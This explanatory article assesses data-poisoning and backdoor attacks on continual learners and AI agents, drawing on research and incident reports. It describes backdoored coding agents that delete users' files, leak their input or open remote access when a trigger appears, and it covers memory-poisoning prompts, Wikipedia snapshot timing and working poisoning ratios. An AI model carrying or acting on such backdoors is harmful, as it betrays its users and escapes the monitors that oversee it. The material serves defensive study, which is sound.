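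An attacker can poison Wikipedia for free. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia took on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before it was copied. The snapshot would keep the bad text even if an editor removed it moments later. A developer who updated a model from every snapshot would give the attacker two chances a month.

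After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which use a hash of each original image to detect replacements. The researchers also added support for these checks to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

The checks can also reject harmless images, because images on the web change for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed since the dataset's release, and a strict check would reject all of them. The team found nothing malicious in a sample of the domains involved.

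With $1,000, an attacker could poison a large enough share of the training data for some backdoors, but a smaller share than most attacks on continual learning require. The *PACOL* attack poisoned 1 to 5% of a task's images, and Pawlak and colleagues had to corrupt nearly every image in the classes they attacked. Small updates are easier targets, because poisoning 1% of a 10,000-example update takes only 100 examples.

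### Which products learn from live use?

An attacker who poisons live data also needs a product that trains on it. As van de Ven and colleagues note, companies often retrain from scratch at intervals instead of updating a model continuously. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot can remember things about a user by storing facts and instructions outside the model, which doesn't require new training.

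In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said it trained its code-suggestion model, Tab, on whether users accepted the suggestions, and that it released versions with updated weights throughout the day. An attacker could open accounts and accept only bad suggestions, but this feedback would be mixed with every other user's. The attacker also couldn't choose the training examples directly, although most published attacks assume they can.

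Spam filters and the industrial detectors that NIST describes are closer to the research setting, because they must keep adapting to new data. Developers rarely publish the details of these systems, so it is hard to say how many are vulnerable to the attacks that researchers have tested.

### Attacks that have happened

The best-known case is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it began repeating offensive messages within hours and later produced its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. The company apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

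The chatbot Tay, often cited as an example of data poisoning, is stronger evidence that users will abuse such a system than that they changed its weights. A chatbot can repeat a message without learning anything from it.

Spammers have attacked a learning system more directly. In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported that spammers had tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These were attempts, so they don't show how much damage the method can do.

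More recent cases involve an assistant's memory. In early 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses and one a security vendor. Free tools made the buttons easy to create.

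Microsoft counted attempts to plant false memories, not how many the assistants saved. The attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier.

In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint warned of a more harmful version. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes Forcepoint's example, in which hidden text on a web page about travel disruption names a fake emergency booking service. A user's assistant saves the name and recommends the service a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. This delay is the main difference from ordinary prompt injection, whose effect usually ends with the conversation (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

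Forcepoint's example is hypothetical. The academic evidence behind such warnings includes MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries. It planted false records more than 95% of the time and then had the intended effect more than 70% of the time. But according to TechRadar, a later paper called the test conditions idealised.

Attackers have also reached the suppliers of AI code. In November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents. Both stole login credentials as soon as Python started (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*). In June, a worm had compromised dozens of Microsoft's code repositories, also to steal credentials (Expert Insights, *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*).

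Both attacks aimed to steal credentials, not to corrupt a model. But code that can read credentials on a training machine could often also change the loss calculation or the replay sampler, so attackers could realistically get the access they need for an update-pipeline attack.

In at least one confirmed case, an insider interfered with training. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting model training in a research project. It denied reports of much larger losses. The company gave few technical details, so it isn't clear whether the intern changed the data, the update process or the selection of examples.

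### Microsoft's demonstrations on coding agents

Microsoft published several studies of backdoored agents in November 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. When the trigger appears, the agent runs the attacker's command.

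Microsoft also found that the most capable AI agents can detect these edits. It had not seen anyone use the technique in practice (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

Two days after the Lazarus post, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) could make coding agents run malicious code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of such an attack. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it for download. When a coding agent that uses the model reads the trigger during its work, for example in a file in a code repository, it runs a command that deletes the user's files, leaks the commands they type or gives the attacker remote access.

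The attack worked on two models, with 4 and 9 billion weights. Each fine-tuning run needed only one high-end processor, so the attacker doesn't need to be a large organisation. But the attack needed a lot of poisoned data, especially to work on code unlike the training tasks.

| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Success on unfamiliar repositories (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0 |
| 25 | 33–63 |
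| 50 | 84–95 |

(The team tested the rates in the first row with only one of the three commands.)

For every poisoned example, the attacker also added a matching clean one without the trigger, to stop the agent from running the command at the wrong time. With 25 poisoned examples per 100 original clean ones, this brought the total to 150, so one in six training examples was poisoned. An attacker who publishes a whole model can easily poison that share of its training data. This would be much harder for an attacker who slips poisoned examples into an open dataset that other developers use, a scenario in ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*.

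Fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary programming. Syros and colleagues then trained them briefly with reinforcement learning, and report that this recovered most or all of the loss. This is clearest for the smaller model, whose score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31% to 24% and then rose to 36%. It ended up scoring higher than the clean model, but the clean model had not received the same extra training. The larger model's score on a bug-fixing test fell from 54% to 47% and stayed there, although it recovered on the tasks the model finished within the time limit.

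The backdoor was as strong after the attacker ran 12 to 22 steps of reinforcement learning as it was before. This doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive a new owner's updates, because the training was short, and Zhan and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning erases backdoors much more than reinforcement learning does.

A careful user could also find signs of the attack, because the attacker trains the models to mention the trigger in the reasoning they write before acting. When the models weren't trained to mention it, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 84–95% to 1% or less. In the team's example, the agent's final reply mentions only the ordinary task, but a monitor that read the reasoning or checked each command could catch the attack.

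### Who could get the access?

The table compares the access that different people could plausibly get with the attacks it would allow.

| Attacker | Plausible access | What it allows | Evidence from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | A small share of public data, a user account or a page that an agent reads | Simple backdoors, misleading feedback and false memories | Spam reports and memory prompts; Carlini and colleagues found no poisoning in two web datasets |
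| Data supplier | Every example in one batch or class, but not the model | The attacks by Pawlak and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues | No confirmed case found |
| Model supplier | The weights and all training before release | Backdoors built to survive later training | Demonstrations only |
| Code supplier | Code that runs on the training machine | A changed loss calculation or replay sampler | Stolen credentials |
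| Insider | The code, weights, buffer and logs | All of the attacks, including BrainWash and *Amnesia* | One confirmed case of disrupted training, with few details |

Several well-known attacks require an unusual combination of access. BrainWash, for example, needs the victim's current weights and the ability to alter the next task's images. An outsider might be able to alter the images but would rarely have the weights. An insider could have both, but could often do the same damage more simply, for instance by editing the weights.

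### How far do the experiments resemble real systems?

Most experiments on continual learners use small photographs or handwritten digits, split into 5 to 20 tasks. Real data is rarely divided so clearly, and an attacker may not know when one task ends and the next begins. Many experiments also tell the network which task each image belongs to, which can make an attack look stronger than it is in practice. When Lin and colleagues recreated the Latent Task Backdoor as data poisoning and didn't tell the network the task, the attack mostly failed on common replay-based learners, although other conditions had also changed.

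Replay buffers in these studies are small as well. *Amnesia* used a buffer of 500 images, whereas the game-playing systems of Rolnick and colleagues stored millions of frames. *Amnesia*'s attack became more effective as the buffer grew, so a larger buffer might not be safer, but nobody appears to have tested the attack on a buffer of millions.

The tests also leave out many of the defender's advantages. For example, a company might compare the new model with the old one on live traffic and go back to the old one if users complain.

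The most common objection is that these attacks often assume the attacker has a copy of the victim's model. This assumption is more realistic than it used to be. Cursor built Composer 2 on a model whose weights anyone could download, so an attacker could have practised on the same base model. But the attacker wouldn't have the weights after Cursor's own training, and some attacks, such as the one Zhi and colleagues tested on active learning, depend heavily on having the exact model.

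Over time, researchers have also assumed that the attacker has less knowledge and access. In 2022, Li and Ditzler's attacker needed the current weights and real data from both the old and the new task. A year later, BrainWash did not need the old data. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues' attacker supplied images of one class and never saw the victim's model. In 2025, Pawlak and colleagues' attacker knew only a single batch. In 2026, Aden-Ali and colleagues selected preference data that gave hidden traits to models from several different families.

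However, attackers who know less usually have to alter more data, and Nguyen and colleagues' method is specific to learners that use prompts with a frozen model. The trend also isn't uniform. Of two papers from 2026, *Amnesia* gives the attacker control of the replay sampler, and *Kerkoporta* gives the attacker control of the entire fine-tuning run. There is evidence that attackers no longer need the model, but much less evidence that an outsider without it, and with only a small share of the data, could seriously damage a continual learner.

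### Has anyone carried out a selection attack?

No one appears to have reported a confirmed selection attack on a deployed system. The closest real cases are the attacks on code suppliers, which show that outsiders can sometimes run their own code on developers' machines. With that access, an attacker could change a sampler, but stealing credentials or data offers a quicker reward. Making a competitor's model forget things would appeal mainly to a saboteur.

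The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. In an essay on the sabotage of AI systems, Banerjee points out that victims are reluctant to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to publicize their attacks. Selection attacks are especially likely to go unreported, because the victim may never suspect one.
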